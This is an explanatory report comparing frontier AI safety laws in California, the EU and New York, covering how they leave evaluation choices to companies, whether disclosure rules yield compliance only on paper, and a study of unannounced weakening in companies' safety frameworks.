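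**Penalties.** A large developer faces a penalty of up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity, for failing to publish or send a compliant document, making a forbidden statement, failing to report an incident or breaking its own framework. Only the Attorney General can sue to collect it. That maximum is 0.2% of the annual revenue of the smallest company that could have to pay it. SB 1047 would have capped the penalty for a first violation at 10% of the cost of the computing used in training, according to the Future of Privacy Forum. For a training run that used $200 million of computing, the cap would have been $20 million.

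### Where Europe and New York differ

The EU's rules start at 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's threshold, and the European AI Office can exempt a model above that line or include one below it. The AI Act itself is binding, but signing the Code is optional. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI have signed its chapter on safety and security. Meta has not, so it must show by other means that it complies with the Act. Kodama and Chen (2026), in *Frontier AI safety regulations*, quote official guidelines suggesting that such a company compare its measures with the Code's and expect more requests for information.

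Under Europe's arrangement, the regulator gets more information than in California and the public gets less. A signatory sends the AI Office its framework, which explains, among other things, how it decides whether a risk is acceptable. Before putting a model on the European market, it also submits a report on the model's architecture and capabilities, the tests and safeguards, and why the remaining risk is acceptable. According to METR's comparison of the laws, it has to publish summaries of these documents only "if and insofar as" they are necessary to assess or mitigate the risk. In California, anyone can read the framework, and the state receives little non-public information beyond incident reports and summaries of internal risk.

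The Code is also more specific about testing. Signatories must bring in independent outside evaluators for each new frontier model, unless it is similar to or safer than one already assessed. It recommends giving evaluators at least 20 business days of access before release. Where appropriate and secure, they should also have versions of the model with minimal guardrails and be able to read its chain of thought. SB 53 requires a company only to describe how it uses outside assessors and to report how far they took part, so a company could presumably report that they took no part.

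New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the final RAISE Act on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), a note by the law firm Wiley. Its definitions follow California's almost word for word, including the narrow definition of a critical safety incident, so New York's shorter deadline would not have led to a report on the Hugging Face hack. The Act's text, published by the New York State Senate as *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), differs from SB 53 in several other ways. A framework must describe "in detail" how the company "handles" the ten subjects. Repeat violations can cost $3 million. The Act has no whistleblower clause, but it requires large developers to register with the state, name their main owners and pay the running costs of a new office in the Department of Financial Services.

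The new office's power to make rules may matter most. The office can add reporting and publication requirements without new legislation, so New York could make frameworks more specific as the science improves. But it made its first full-time hire only in September 2026 (Spangler, 2026, *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*). By mid-November, it had opened registration and the state's attorney general had announced an enforcement unit (EconoTimes, 2026, *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act*). Illinois has passed a similar law that also requires companies to hire outside auditors from 2028.

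| | California, SB 53 | EU Code of Practice | New York, RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing threshold | More than 10^26 operations | More than 10^25, with exceptions | More than 10^26 |
| Safety framework | Public | Sent to the AI Office; public summary only where necessary | Public, and "in detail" |
| Report on a new model | Public summary of risk assessments and results | Full report to the AI Office; public summary only where necessary | As in California |
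| Outside evaluators | Company describes its approach | Required for most new frontier models | Company describes its approach |
| Deadline for reporting incidents | 15 days; 24 hours if lives are at risk | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | 72 hours; 24 hours if lives are at risk |
| Enforcement | Attorney General, since January 2026 | AI Office, from August 2026 | Attorney General, from January 2027 |

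### What the company still decides

SB 53 specifies which documents a company must produce, what subjects they must cover and when they are due, and it prohibits false statements in them. It leaves to the company nearly every decision that determines whether a model is safe enough to release. The company chooses the capability threshold, the test and the safeguards, and decides how hard to push the model during testing and how much risk is acceptable. It also decides when a model has changed enough to need a new report.

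The invented model M scored 54% with one attempt at each question and 63% with ten. SB 53 would require its developer to publish how it defines its threshold, which is better than keeping it private. But the company could lawfully set that threshold at 60% or 90%. It could also allow either one attempt per question or ten, as long as it followed its framework and did not mislead anyone. It would have to summarise the results of its assessments, though it could argue that the ten-attempt run was exploratory and not part of an assessment. California's legislature called for "standardized" reporting, but the act prescribes no common test or format, so readers may be unable to compare M with a rival's model.

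Europe leaves many of the same choices to the company. Kwon and Casper point out that signatories set their own risk tiers and decide what makes a risk acceptable. But they must defend the decision to a regulator that can ask questions. An outside evaluator could run the ten-attempt test itself if it had three or four weeks and a version of M that does not refuse dangerous requests.

### The argument over that freedom

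Anthropic argued for flexibility in July 2025, two months before SB 53 became law. It proposed that large developers publish a framework and system cards, certify that they follow the framework, and face legal liability for lying about their compliance. It opposed "rigid government-imposed standards," arguing that evaluation methods go out of date within months. It also argued that a law would stop companies from withdrawing disclosures that were then voluntary, and that making lying a clear violation would allow existing whistleblower protections to apply.

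Anthropic would have to obey any new rules, so it had an interest in light ones. But it did not ask for a law that covered as few companies as possible. One threshold it had discussed, about $100 million in annual revenue, was a fifth of the one California adopted. Its point about outdated standards has also held up. A law that required Anthropic's old quick tests of biological knowledge would now require useless work, and SB 53's own computing threshold is already out of date. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), by John Bailey, likewise calls mandated transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than prescriptive rules can.

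But the argument does not justify all the freedom that SB 53 leaves to companies. A rule that a company must report every score it obtained would not go out of date when the tests changed. Rules to close the governance gaps in the companies' frameworks, such as the lack of internal audit, would not go out of date either, yet the act requires little more on governance than a description of the company's approach.

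Opponents of regulation also object to the cost. President Trump has ordered federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that stand in the way of a "minimally burdensome national standard", and the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine thinks the California and New York acts could be prime targets (*NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers*, 2026). The objection is weak against SB 53 alone, because the act spares small companies most of its duties and the large ones were mostly writing frameworks and system cards already. It is stronger against several states regulating at once, each with its own deadlines and forms. SB 53 offers some relief by letting the Office of Emergency Services accept reports made under an equivalent federal rule, but Congress or a federal agency would have to create one.

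Other critics think the law requires far too little. In January 2026, Stanford Law School's *California's "Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act" Gap Analysis* rated SB 53 against ten principles on a scale from 0 to 3. The act scored 2 ("partial") on security, transparency and cooperation, 1 ("vague") on safety, accountability, governance, reliability and human-centred design, and 0 ("absent") on explainability and data stewardship. It provides no power to prohibit a release, no mandatory audit and no dedicated regulator, which the paper lists among the main gaps. The paper concludes that controlling catastrophic risk requires demonstrated capabilities and verified compliance, whereas SB 53 "merely provides disclosure of intentions".

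The scores deserve little weight because they measure the act against a framework that covers matters SB 53 was never meant to address, such as intellectual property in training data. Stanford Law School's *AI Life Cycle Core Principles Framework Scoring Analysis* (2025), which applied the same framework to an earlier version of the bill, was the unedited output of Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.1. The phrase "disclosure of intentions" is also too harsh, because the act requires companies to disclose results as well as plans, and to carry out those plans. But the criticism about verification is right, because a company's duty to follow its own framework is worth much less if nobody outside the company can see whether it does.

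### Models that never leave the company

The laws are weakest on models that a company uses only in-house. Kwon and Casper examined the rules as of January 2026 and found three gaps.

It is unclear how far the laws apply to a company's internal use of its models. SB 53 and RAISE both define "deploy" as making a model available to a third party, so a company doesn't have to publish a report on a model that only its employees use. The company's framework must say how it reviews its risk assessments before it uses a model "extensively internally", but neither act defines "extensively". It could refer to the number of users, the amount of computing, or how much the company relies on the model's work. The EU's AI Act covers internal use less directly. It applies to systems that a company puts into service "for own use", and one of its recitals treats a general-purpose model as placed on the market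 once its developer builds it into such a system. Kwon and Casper think this would cover most internal models that do real work, but the boundaries are untested.

Timing creates another gap. A public release gives regulators an obvious point at which to require a report, but a model used internally may have no such point. Staff try it out, come to rely on it, connect it to more tools and keep training it. Kwon and Casper imagine a system that its developer assesses in January and then adjusts every day through February. By March it may be far more capable, although the company judged each change too small to report. California requires summaries of internal risk every three months or on another reasonable schedule that the company specifies. In New York, the office must agree to the alternative schedule. Europe ties reassessment to events, such as a model gaining new tools, but the company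 decides whether an event has materially undermined its earlier safety case.

Regulators still lack information about companies' internal models, and they cannot ask about a model they do not know exists. New York's register will show officials which companies to ask, but not what those companies are running. In Europe, companies must submit the detailed model report when they put a model on the market, so for a purely internal model the AI Office mainly receives the framework, which describes the company's processes only at a high level. Incident reports help after something has gone wrong, but they do not give officials information about ordinary use to compare the incident with.

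None of these gaps is easy to fix. Legislators could base duties on what a model does, such as whether it performs work the company depends on or can reach sensitive infrastructure. That would target the risk well, but regulators would have to rely on the company's own account. Legislators could instead set a threshold for the total computing a company uses to run a model internally. Officials could check this more easily, but it might cover harmless systems and miss dangerous ones. New York's office could try either approach through its rulemaking power. SB 53 gives California's Office of Emergency Services no comparable power, so a company there can use its own interpretation of "extensively" until a court or the legislature provides another.

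## Why might disclosure rules produce compliance only on paper?

SB 53 leaves the thresholds, tests and safeguards to the companies. Someone who distrusts disclosure laws can turn that into a forecast:

1. The law describes a company's duty in general terms.
2. The company decides for itself what would satisfy the law, and builds that.
3. Officials, journalists and judges can see the resulting documents and committees but not the daily work behind them, so they judge the company by what they can see.
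4. The company gains little by making its conduct match, and the documents and the conduct drift apart.

Disclosure rules can produce compliance only on paper even when nobody lies. Sociologists studying schools, hospitals, employers and auditors worked out most of the argument for this long before frontier AI existed.

### Schools, employers and auditors

The idea of drift comes from Meyer and Rowan's *Institutionalized Organizations* (1977). They argued that organisations often adopt formal structures, such as departments, policies and procedures, because outsiders expect them to, whereas most theorists had assumed that organisations adopt them to help coordinate the work. A school with the expected departments and certified teachers gains legitimacy and funding, whether or not the children learn more.

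But the structure an organisation is expected to adopt is general and may not fit its particular work. A government-mandated curriculum, for example, may not suit a school's pupils. If the school enforces the curriculum strictly, it teaches badly, and if it openly drops the curriculum, it loses its standing. An organisation can avoid both problems through what Meyer and Rowan call decoupling, in which it keeps the official structure on display while its staff do the work as they think best.

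"Institutionalized Organizations: Formal Structure as Myth and Ceremony" describes several signs that an organisation is complying only on paper. Managers delegate to professionals and don't look closely, inspections become a formality, and the organisation avoids collecting data on its own results. It also states its goals as activities: "Hospitals treat, not cure, patients." A safety framework can state its goals this way too. A company that promises to "evaluate" its models for biological risk can truthfully report that it did so, no matter how thorough the evaluation was.

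According to Meyer and Rowan, accrediting bodies, boards and government agencies tend to accept credentials at face value, partly because inspecting them closely implies distrust. A regulator may therefore accept a company's disclosures without asking hard questions, even when it has the power to ask them.

Lauren Edelman, a sociologist of law, explained how vague laws can lead to compliance only on paper. The American Civil Rights Act banned discrimination at work on grounds such as race and sex but did not clearly define "discrimination". According to Talking About Organizations' *Organizations and Law*, the notes to a podcast on her work, Edelman argued in a 1992 article that this left employers to decide what the word meant and how to measure their own compliance. SB 53 similarly doesn't define "extensively" or "material". Stanford Law School's gap analysis notes that the act also requires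 a company to describe its cybersecurity but doesn't specify which threats the security should withstand.

Employers responded to the Civil Rights Act with grievance procedures and anti-harassment policies. In *When organizations rule* (2011), Edelman, Krieger and colleagues found that these became symbols of compliance inside companies and then influenced how judges understood compliance. They called this legal endogeneity, because organisations helped shape the meaning of the law that was supposed to govern them.

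The same could happen with SB 53's exemption for reasonable statements made in good faith. Suppose California sued the developer of the invented model M for reporting only the score from one attempt at each question. A judge would want to know what a reasonable developer does. If every developer allows one attempt, then one attempt looks reasonable, and the industry's habit has become the legal standard. (The process can also raise the standard. If the leading companies all allowed ten attempts, the developer of M would have a harder time in court.)

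Beginning in the early 1980s, auditing in Britain and North America spread from company accounts to medicine, teaching and the environment. Power's *The Audit Society* (1997) attributes this growth to political demands for accountability. An auditor can't redo a hospital's work, so she checks the hospital's own system of controls. The hospital then has a reason to produce the records she will look for. An auditor of M's developer might confirm that the evaluation team completed a risk assessment, that an executive signed it and that the file is in order, and never learn that a biologist on the team thought the conclusion was wrong.

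Even a reader with access to everything may learn less than she expects. *Seeing without knowing* (Ananny and Crawford, 2018) lists ten reasons why looking inside a system does not amount to understanding or governing it. A company can bury an important fact under many trivial ones. A snapshot of software that keeps changing goes out of date. Google's engineers had full access to their own photo-labelling software and still could not say exactly why it labelled Black people as gorillas. Disclosure may also fail to shame a company powerful enough to ignore embarrassment. This matters for safety frameworks because the early ones relied on embarrassment to keep companies honest.

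### Who makes this argument about AI companies?

*The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (Shen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) warns that companies may comply only on paper with laws on training data, such as California's AB 2013, which requires developers to post summaries of the data they used. Companies may make "technically compliant but low-quality disclosures", for example by listing thousands of sources without indicating which ones matter. The paper also cites the scholar Monika Zalnieriute, who argues that "transparency-washing" benefits large technology companies by giving an illusion of change.

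*California's Disclosure Gambit*, a Stanford Law School essay on SB 53, applies a similar criticism to safety. It argues that the act expects companies to say what they are doing without making them prove that it works. It says such a law would not have prevented the Chernobyl disaster but "would have created an appearance of regulatory oversight".

These critics still want governments to regulate disclosure. Shen and colleagues call for standard formats, a clearly responsible agency and penalties in proportion to the violation. The Stanford essay recommends performance standards and real enforcement. The theory of performative compliance is therefore at least as useful to people who want stronger laws as to people who want none. Anyone who argues that openness must come from within because a law may produce only paperwork also has to show that a better law would fail in the same way.

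### When published words create liability

Legal penalties can encourage companies to weaken their commitments. A company that broke its voluntary framework risked its reputation, and under SB 53 it also risks a lawsuit from the state. The law firm ZwillGen advises developers to ensure "rigorous compliance" with their new frameworks, since misleading statements may now bring civil liability. A company can lower that risk by keeping its promises more carefully or by promising less. Promising less is cheaper, since a lawyer can reword the framework without any change to the engineering.

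Suppose the developer of M had published this commitment before the law took effect:

*Before release, we will give each model ten attempts at every question and count the best answer. If it scores 60% or more, we will not release it until an outside team has spent 20 working days trying to defeat its safeguards.*

Its lawyers now go through the sentence looking for ways in which a careful, well-meaning company could end up breaking it.

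| Original | Rewritten | The lawyer's reason |
|---|---|---|
| Ten attempts, counting the best answer | "Methods we consider appropriate" | A better method may appear, and switching to it would break the promise |
| A score of 60% or more | "Results that indicate materially elevated risk" | A few faulty questions could push a harmless model over the line |
| We will not release it | "We will apply proportionate safeguards" | Executives may have a good reason to go ahead |
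| An outside team, for 20 working days | "Which may include external testing" | The team might finish in 18 days, or be unavailable |

Each reason is sensible, but M scored 63% with ten attempts, so the original wording would have blocked its release until the outside team had finished. Under the new wording, the company can release M the next day, and the state would struggle to find any fact that proved a breach. The public would not see a broken promise either, because the company has removed the commitment that the release would have broken.

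The evaluation team may keep running ten attempts as before. But if someone suggests skipping the slow test a week before a launch, nobody can reply that the framework requires it.

The company could have addressed the lawyer's concerns without vague wording. It could have promised "at least ten attempts, or any method that produces a higher score", which would bind the company while leaving room for better methods. It could also have kept the 60% line, stated who may overrule it, and promised to publish their reasons. Lawyers have little reason to propose such wording unless someone senior wants the commitment to survive. There are also good reasons to loosen the original, since fixed commitments can put staff under pressure to conclude that a model is safe, as Karnofsky reported from Anthropic.

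SB 53's good-faith exemption covers a company's statements but not its failure to follow its own framework. An honest mistake about a past test result therefore carries less legal risk than an honest failure to keep a promise about a future one. If liability makes companies vague, it should affect frameworks more than system cards, because frameworks are mostly promises, while system cards are mostly reports.

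Reports carry a different risk, which Shen and colleagues identify in the case of training data. A company that fully discloses its sources may give evidence to people who want to sue it under copyright or privacy law, and it could lose far more in those suits than it would for an incomplete disclosure. The same could happen with safety. Suppose, as a hypothetical, that publishing a worrying result in full raises a company's chance of losing a future $500 million injury suit by one percentage point. The expected cost is 0.01 × $500 million, or $5 million. If a thin summary has a one-in-ten chance of drawing SB 53's maximum penalty for one violation, its expected cost is 0.1 × $1 million, or $100,000, and even a certain penalty would cost only $1 million.

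However, if the injury suit does come, the plaintiff's lawyers may obtain the full result anyway, and a jury will probably think worse of a company that hid it. A company that takes this seriously could decide that disclosing the full result is less risky. The legal-risk argument therefore holds only if companies believe that hidden results usually stay hidden.

SB 53 also limits how vague a framework can be. ZwillGen's note warns that companies may have to update their existing protocols to be as specific as the law requires, so a company with a thin framework may have to add to it. The law is likely to improve the weakest frameworks and to tempt companies with the strongest ones to trim them. New York's requirement to describe matters "in detail" should leave less room for trimming, if officials there enforce it.

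### Three gaps between a disclosure and its purpose

Shen and colleagues sort the ways a disclosure law can fail into three categories. They write about training data, but the categories also apply to safety.

Shen and colleagues use the term "specification gap" for the mismatch between a law's aim and the information it requires. Someone who wants to know whether a model was trained on her personal details has to be able to query the training data, but the laws they examined only require companies to describe it. Safety rules have similar gaps. SB 53, for instance, prescribes no common test for comparing models and does not clearly require M's developer to publish the ten-attempt score or the biologist's objection.

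The enforcement gap is the difference between what a law requires and what anyone makes companies do. Shen and colleagues illustrate it with American food labels, which reformers often hold up as a model for AI. In 1994 the Food and Drug Administration sampled products at random and found that 48% misstated their vitamin A and C content. The agency later stopped checking labels by random sampling, and between 1998 and 2008 it won only two court injunctions over misleading labels. An AI model is harder to check than a food label, because anyone can buy a can of food and send it to a laboratory, but outsiders can test only the public version of a model.

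SB 53 has stronger enforcement provisions on paper than AB 2013, the training-data law. AB 2013 names no agency to enforce it, and the general consumer law that would probably apply carries penalties of up to $2,500 per violation. SB 53 has the Attorney General enforce it and allows penalties of up to $1 million per violation. But Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) argues that the state will have to rely on media reports, whistleblowers and the Attorney General's own suspicions to find violations. Rival companies cannot help enforce SB 53 by suing under it, whereas the juice maker POM Wonderful was able to use another law to challenge Coca-Cola's claims about pomegranate juice.

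Even a law that closed both gaps, so that every company published accurate and relevant results, would leave the impact gap if nobody acted on them. Shen and colleagues note that readers may not understand a disclosure, may have no better product to switch to, or may exert pressure that companies can satisfy with cosmetic changes. For example, after American law required food labels to list sesame, producers began to report it more often because they were less likely to be penalized for over-reporting it than for under-reporting it.

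Consumer pressure is probably even weaker for catastrophic risk. A shopper with a sesame allergy can protect herself by reading the label, but a programmer who picks the safest model faces almost the same risk of an AI-assisted epidemic as one who picks the most dangerous. Safety disclosures therefore need readers who can do more than switch products, such as regulators, insurers, investors or large customers. Shen and colleagues recommend designing disclosures for experts and journalists who can interpret them for everyone else. SaferAI does this kind of work by scoring the frameworks, though a low score has no legal consequence.

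### How well does the argument hold up?

Companies can decouple their formal policies from their practice even without a law. Meyer and Rowan include public opinion, social prestige and the views of important constituents among the pressures that lead organisations to adopt structures for show. Their theory therefore predicts hollow voluntary frameworks as readily as hollow mandatory ones, and the companies' record before SB 53 includes some possible examples, such as xAI's removal of hacking thresholds that its model had exceeded. An argument that mandates are *worse* than promises has to rely on the parts of the theory that depend on law, which are fear of liability and courts' tendency to accept an industry's habits.

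Whether a bland safety framework is an improvement also depends on what the company would have published without the law. Brookings' *What is California’s AI safety law* describes SB 53 as an attempt to turn voluntary commitments into accountability that others can monitor and enforce. A bland framework is better than nothing because it gives critics a text to work with, but the public loses something if it replaces a candid one.

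Organizations sometimes come to follow rules they adopted for show. In *From Ritual to Reality* (2010), the sociologist András Tilcsik studied a government agency in a post-communist country that had adopted formal budgeting rules while its officials went on deciding much as before. To keep up appearances, the agency recruited people who could explain and defend the rules. These recruits believed in what they were defending, and as they gained influence, the agency began to follow the rules. A frontier developer that has to publish regular risk summaries likewise needs people who can write them, and some of those people will care whether the summaries are true. But one case can't show how often this happens, and a company that has its lawyers write the summaries may never hire such people.

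Meyer and Rowan were less cynical than the phrase "compliance on paper" suggests. They thought people who publicly commit to a structure often work hard behind the scenes to make things turn out well, and they declined to judge whether decoupled organisations serve society badly. M's evaluators might test more thoroughly than their vague framework requires because they are proud of their work. But the public would then be relying on that pride, with no way to tell if it faded.

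The argument that disclosure rules produce compliance only on paper is weakest where outsiders can check conduct directly. According to Meyer and Rowan, organisations whose output is easy to evaluate face buyers with "considerable rights of inspection and control" and have to organise around results. They place research and development units among the organisations whose output is hard to appraise. A frontier developer's work has elements of both. Anyone can see whether it published a system card on the day of release, so a rule about timing should change what companies do. It is much harder to see how rigorous the tests behind the card were, so the argument applies fully there unless someone from outside gets access to the company. Meyer and Rowan add that how easily an organisation's work can be evaluated may change, because organisations and the people around them can redefine the work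 to make it easier or harder to inspect.

The theory has also not been tested rigorously. In *Twenty-five years of the audit society*, Power (2024) looks back at his book and discusses the criticism that he tended to "sample on the dependent variable". He had looked for and found cases in which auditing had become a ritual, but such cases cannot show how often auditing works. Critics of AI companies can make a similar mistake if they treat a short framework as evasive and a long one as an attempt to overwhelm the reader, because then neither document could count as evidence against the theory.

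### What would count for and against it

A change to a company's framework after SB 53 took effect in January 2026 doesn't by itself show that the law caused the change. Eight weeks after that date, Anthropic dropped its implied promise to pause, but it cited competition and the difficulty of the science, both of which would have existed without the law. The observations below are more useful because they compare documents with conduct, or statements that carry liability with statements that don't.

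| What to compare | For the argument | Against it |
|---|---|---|
| A company's legally required framework and its voluntary one | The legal document promises less and is vaguer | The two match, or the legal one is stricter |
| Promises before and after they become enforceable | Numbers, deadlines and "we will" disappear | Commitments stay precise, or thin ones gain detail |
| Frameworks and system cards | Promises become vaguer while reports of past tests stay detailed, which would point to liability as the cause | Both become more specific |
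| Documents and working practice | Companies publish new documents but keep the same tests, staffing and release decisions | A company delays a release, adds a test or hires an internal auditor because of the law |
| Company reports and outside findings | Outsiders keep discovering serious problems that companies left out | Companies report embarrassing results before anyone else finds them |
| Work that outsiders can check and work they can't | Conduct improves only where someone can look | Conduct improves in both |
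| Officials' treatment of weak documents | Officials accept a document because it exists | Officials challenge its content and the company changes what it does |

Comparing two documents from the same company is especially informative because competition and immature science should affect both, while the threat of a penalty for breaking a framework applies mainly to the one written for the law.

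## What happened to safety frameworks once the law gave them force?

In response to the new laws, Anthropic and OpenAI each published a compliance framework alongside their voluntary safety policies. Anthropic published its Frontier Compliance Framework on 19 December 2025, two weeks before SB 53 took effect. Anthropic was the first major AI company to explain how it would comply, according to Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan* (2025). OpenAI published its Frontier Governance Framework on 28 May 2026.

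### OpenAI's two frameworks

OpenAI's voluntary policy is the Preparedness Framework, which contains its "High" and "Critical" thresholds. Its newer *Frontier Governance Framework* has the narrower purpose of meeting "the baseline legal requirements" of frontier AI laws. It is OpenAI's official framework under SB 53 and, under the EU Code, the public summary of the company's fuller safety and security framework. When OpenAI (2026) announced the new document, it wrote that the Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation" of how it manages the most serious risks.

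Whether California can enforce a promise by OpenAI depends partly on which document contains it. If a promise appears only in the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI's legal duty to follow its official framework doesn't seem to cover it. SB 53's ban on misleading statements about catastrophic risk could still apply if OpenAI misdescribed its practices in the Preparedness Framework.

The compliance framework covers more kinds of danger than the Preparedness Framework. It deals with the four risks that the EU Code singles out: hacking; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; harmful manipulation, such as election interference; and loss of control, meaning that people can no longer reliably direct or shut down a model. The Preparedness Framework sets thresholds for biological and chemical weapons, hacking, and AI that improves itself. It treats some other subjects, including nuclear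 and radiological weapons, as research topics, according to a summary by the software company Future AGI (2026).

Some of this extra coverage is thin. OpenAI sets no thresholds for harmful manipulation, calls its approach "exploratory", and expects to rely mostly on monitoring models after release. Its thresholds for loss of control are also exploratory, except those for self-improvement.

For weapons and hacking, the compliance framework has three tiers. A model reaches Tier 2 for biology if it gives meaningful help to someone with basic technical training in creating a known threat, and Tier 3 if it could enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new one. These tiers closely match High and Critical, but the compliance framework omits the promise to halt development of a Critical model and requires no particular safeguard at any tier. OpenAI commits only to not deploying a model whose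 remaining risk exceeds "acceptable levels". Because OpenAI decides what is acceptable by a "holistic judgment", a state lawyer would find it hard to prove that it had broken this commitment.

OpenAI is much more precise about procedure. It will review the compliance framework at least every 12 months and publish a changelog with justifications within 30 days of a material update. Its legal department determines which updates are needed and oversees them.

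### Anthropic's two frameworks

Anthropic announced that it would use its compliance framework to meet SB 53 and other legal requirements. The Responsible Scaling Policy would remain voluntary and describe what the company considers best practice, even where that goes beyond the law or differs from it. The July 2026 version of the policy uses "catastrophic risk" for the most severe harms, such as existential threats, while the compliance framework uses SB 53's much lower threshold.

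The compliance framework also covers more risks here. Version 3.0 of the voluntary policy dropped nuclear weapons, radiological weapons and hacking. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, found it odd to drop hacking, since OpenAI and Google both treat it as a core test. Anthropic's compliance framework lists all three among the risks it assesses. The law probably helped to keep them in writing, since Anthropic dropped them from the policy it controls freely but kept them in the one it writes for regulators.

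| Document | Legal status | Main risks | Thresholds |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework | Official framework under SB 53; public summary under the EU Code | Hacking; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; manipulation; loss of control | Three tiers, but none for manipulation |
| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework | Voluntary | Biological and chemical weapons; hacking; self-improvement | High and Critical |
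| Anthropic's Frontier Compliance Framework | Framework for SB 53 and other legal duties | Hacking; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; manipulation; sabotage and loss of control | Tiers for each risk |
| Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy | Voluntary | Chemical and biological weapons; misaligned AI in high-stakes settings; automated research | Four, described in words |

SB 53 holds Anthropic to a threshold only until the company publishes a different one, so its enforceable thresholds can still follow its voluntary ones. A new version of its Responsible Scaling Policy took effect on 8 July 2026. One threshold in the policy covers models that could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or that probably account for a doubling in the pace of AI progress. On 24 July, Anthropic revised the corresponding tier of its compliance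 framework to align with the policy.

### Good housekeeping or a way to avoid liability?

The innocent explanation for having two documents is that they serve different purposes. Laws define catastrophe in their own ways and apply only to some models, and a company may want a policy with a different definition and wider coverage. OpenAI points out that its Preparedness Framework does not depend on legal computing thresholds, so it can cover a dangerous model trained with too little computation to fall under SB 53. Keeping the documents separate also leaves companies freer to make experimental promises, since they would make fewer if every one became enforceable. Karnofsky warns that when staff find a safety requirement unreasonable, they may work hard to meet its letter rather than its spirit.

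Critics can reply that the ambitious promises have ended up where the state cannot enforce them. Version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy introduced public safety goals that the company says are not hard commitments. Mowshowitz asked whether Anthropic had chosen goals "to ensure no violations of SB 53 or RAISE", though he offered no evidence that it had. Anthropic's praise for SB 53 also looks awkward in hindsight. In December 2025 it wrote that the law would ensure that companies' voluntary commitments "can't be abandoned quietly", but in the same announcement it placed its main voluntary commitments in a document outside its SB 53 framework. Two months later it dropped the promise to pause from that document, though openly.

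An honest company and an evasive one might both keep two documents, so it is more useful to compare how the documents treat the same subject. OpenAI's promise to halt development appears only in the voluntary document. *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026), a study of how safety frameworks change, provides another comparison, on Anthropic's security audits. The Responsible Scaling Policy previously described plans for sample-based audits of whether security controls worked, and for periodic attacks on Anthropic's systems by renowned independent experts. Version 3.0 left these plans out. The closest passage in the compliance framework describes Anthropic's controls as "regularly tested and independently reviewed".

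Both examples fit the prediction that liability makes promises vaguer, but the wider list of risks and the firm deadlines don't. This small amount of evidence suggests that the law has made companies address more subjects without making them promise much about each.

### How Zhu measured silent revision

A silent revision is a material change to a safety framework that the company does not identify in its own account of the revision. Zhu, a researcher at the Oxford Internet Institute, set out to count these changes. Earlier studies, such as the SaferAI scores, rated frameworks at a single point in time. The Midas Project, a nonprofit, already logged companies' unannounced edits but had not calculated a rate.

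Zhu collected the public versions of the safety frameworks of all twelve developers that had published one, along with anything they had published about revisions, but could not find three known versions. Seven developers had revised their frameworks at least once under a new version label or date. Zhu traced twelve of those revisions in detail, covering 710 commitments.

A commitment, in this study, is any statement in which a company binds itself to a practice, however weakly. Zhu matched each commitment in the old version with its counterpart in the new one, then looked for commitments that had no predecessor. A change counted as material if it affected at least one of six things:

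- what the commitment covers
- the threshold or event that triggers it
- who has to act
- how strongly it binds the company
- what the company will disclose
- what must happen after a given result

Rewording a sentence is therefore material only if it changes the strength of the commitment, as when "we will" becomes "we may." Zhu counted a commitment as weakened if it became stricter in one respect and looser in another.

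Zhu next asked what someone would learn from the company's account alone. In the earlier example, lawyers for the developer of the invented model M replaced "ten attempts, counting the best answer" with "methods we consider appropriate". If the company announced that it had made its testing commitments more flexible, Zhu would count the change as announced, because the account identifies the kind of commitment and the direction of the change. If it said only that it had "updated" those commitments, the change would be partly announced. If it mentioned only general improvements to the document, the change would be silent.

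There are two versions of the silent revision rate, which differ in how they treat partly announced changes:

*Strict rate = (silent changes + partly announced changes) ÷ all material changes*

*Lenient rate = silent changes ÷ all material changes*

Zhu found 86 material changes between versions 2.2 and 3.0 of Anthropic's policy. Anthropic had announced 28 of them, partly announced 31, and left the other 27 unannounced.

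*Strict rate = (27 + 31) ÷ 86 = 58 ÷ 86, or about 67%*

*Lenient rate = 27 ÷ 86, or about 31%*

Anthropic announced some of the changes, including dropping its promise to pause, but made others without saying so, such as dropping a promise to keep a list of capabilities that might need safeguards stronger than the basic level. The old policy had also called for a full assessment when a model reached a fourfold increase in "effective compute", a measure that combines computing power with improvements in methods. Anthropic announced a new schedule of Risk Reports every three to six months without mentioning that it had removed the fourfold trigger. Zhu counted that change as partly announced.

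Anthropic's account of version 3.0 was more than 14,000 words long, by far the longest in the study, but it contained only three separate items. OpenAI's account of its 2025 revision had twelve items in about 2,000 words, and its strict rate was 57%. Across the eight revisions that came with an account, accounts with more items tended to leave less unmentioned, while length made little difference, though eight revisions are too few to measure either relationship well.

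### What the companies changed, and what they mentioned

Those eight revisions contained 392 material changes, of which 252 (64%) were silent on the strict reading and 118 (30%) on the lenient one. The other four revisions all came from xAI, which published no account of any of them, so Zhu could not calculate a rate for them.

These percentages depend on how finely one divides a document. If a company loosens three related promises and announces only one of the changes, Zhu's main method counts the other two as silent changes. Zhu also calculated the rates by section, treating a whole section as announced if the company had announced any change in it. The strict rate then fell to 49% and the lenient rate to 20%.

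Across all twelve revisions, 230 of the 306 changes to existing commitments (75%) weakened the commitment, removed it or moved it to another document. That share falls to just under half of all material changes when the 173 new commitments are included. Meta's 2026 revision, for example, weakened 11 commitments, strengthened 13 and added 57. Some of the new commitments may be trivial, but the 75% figure alone overstates how much the frameworks weakened.

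Companies were also less forthcoming about weakenings. On the strict reading, 70% of weakenings were silent, compared with 52% of strengthenings. On the lenient reading, the figures were 33% and 30%, a difference that could easily be chance. Companies were therefore about as likely to leave out weakenings entirely as strengthenings, but they more often mentioned the subject of a weakening without making clear that they had weakened it.

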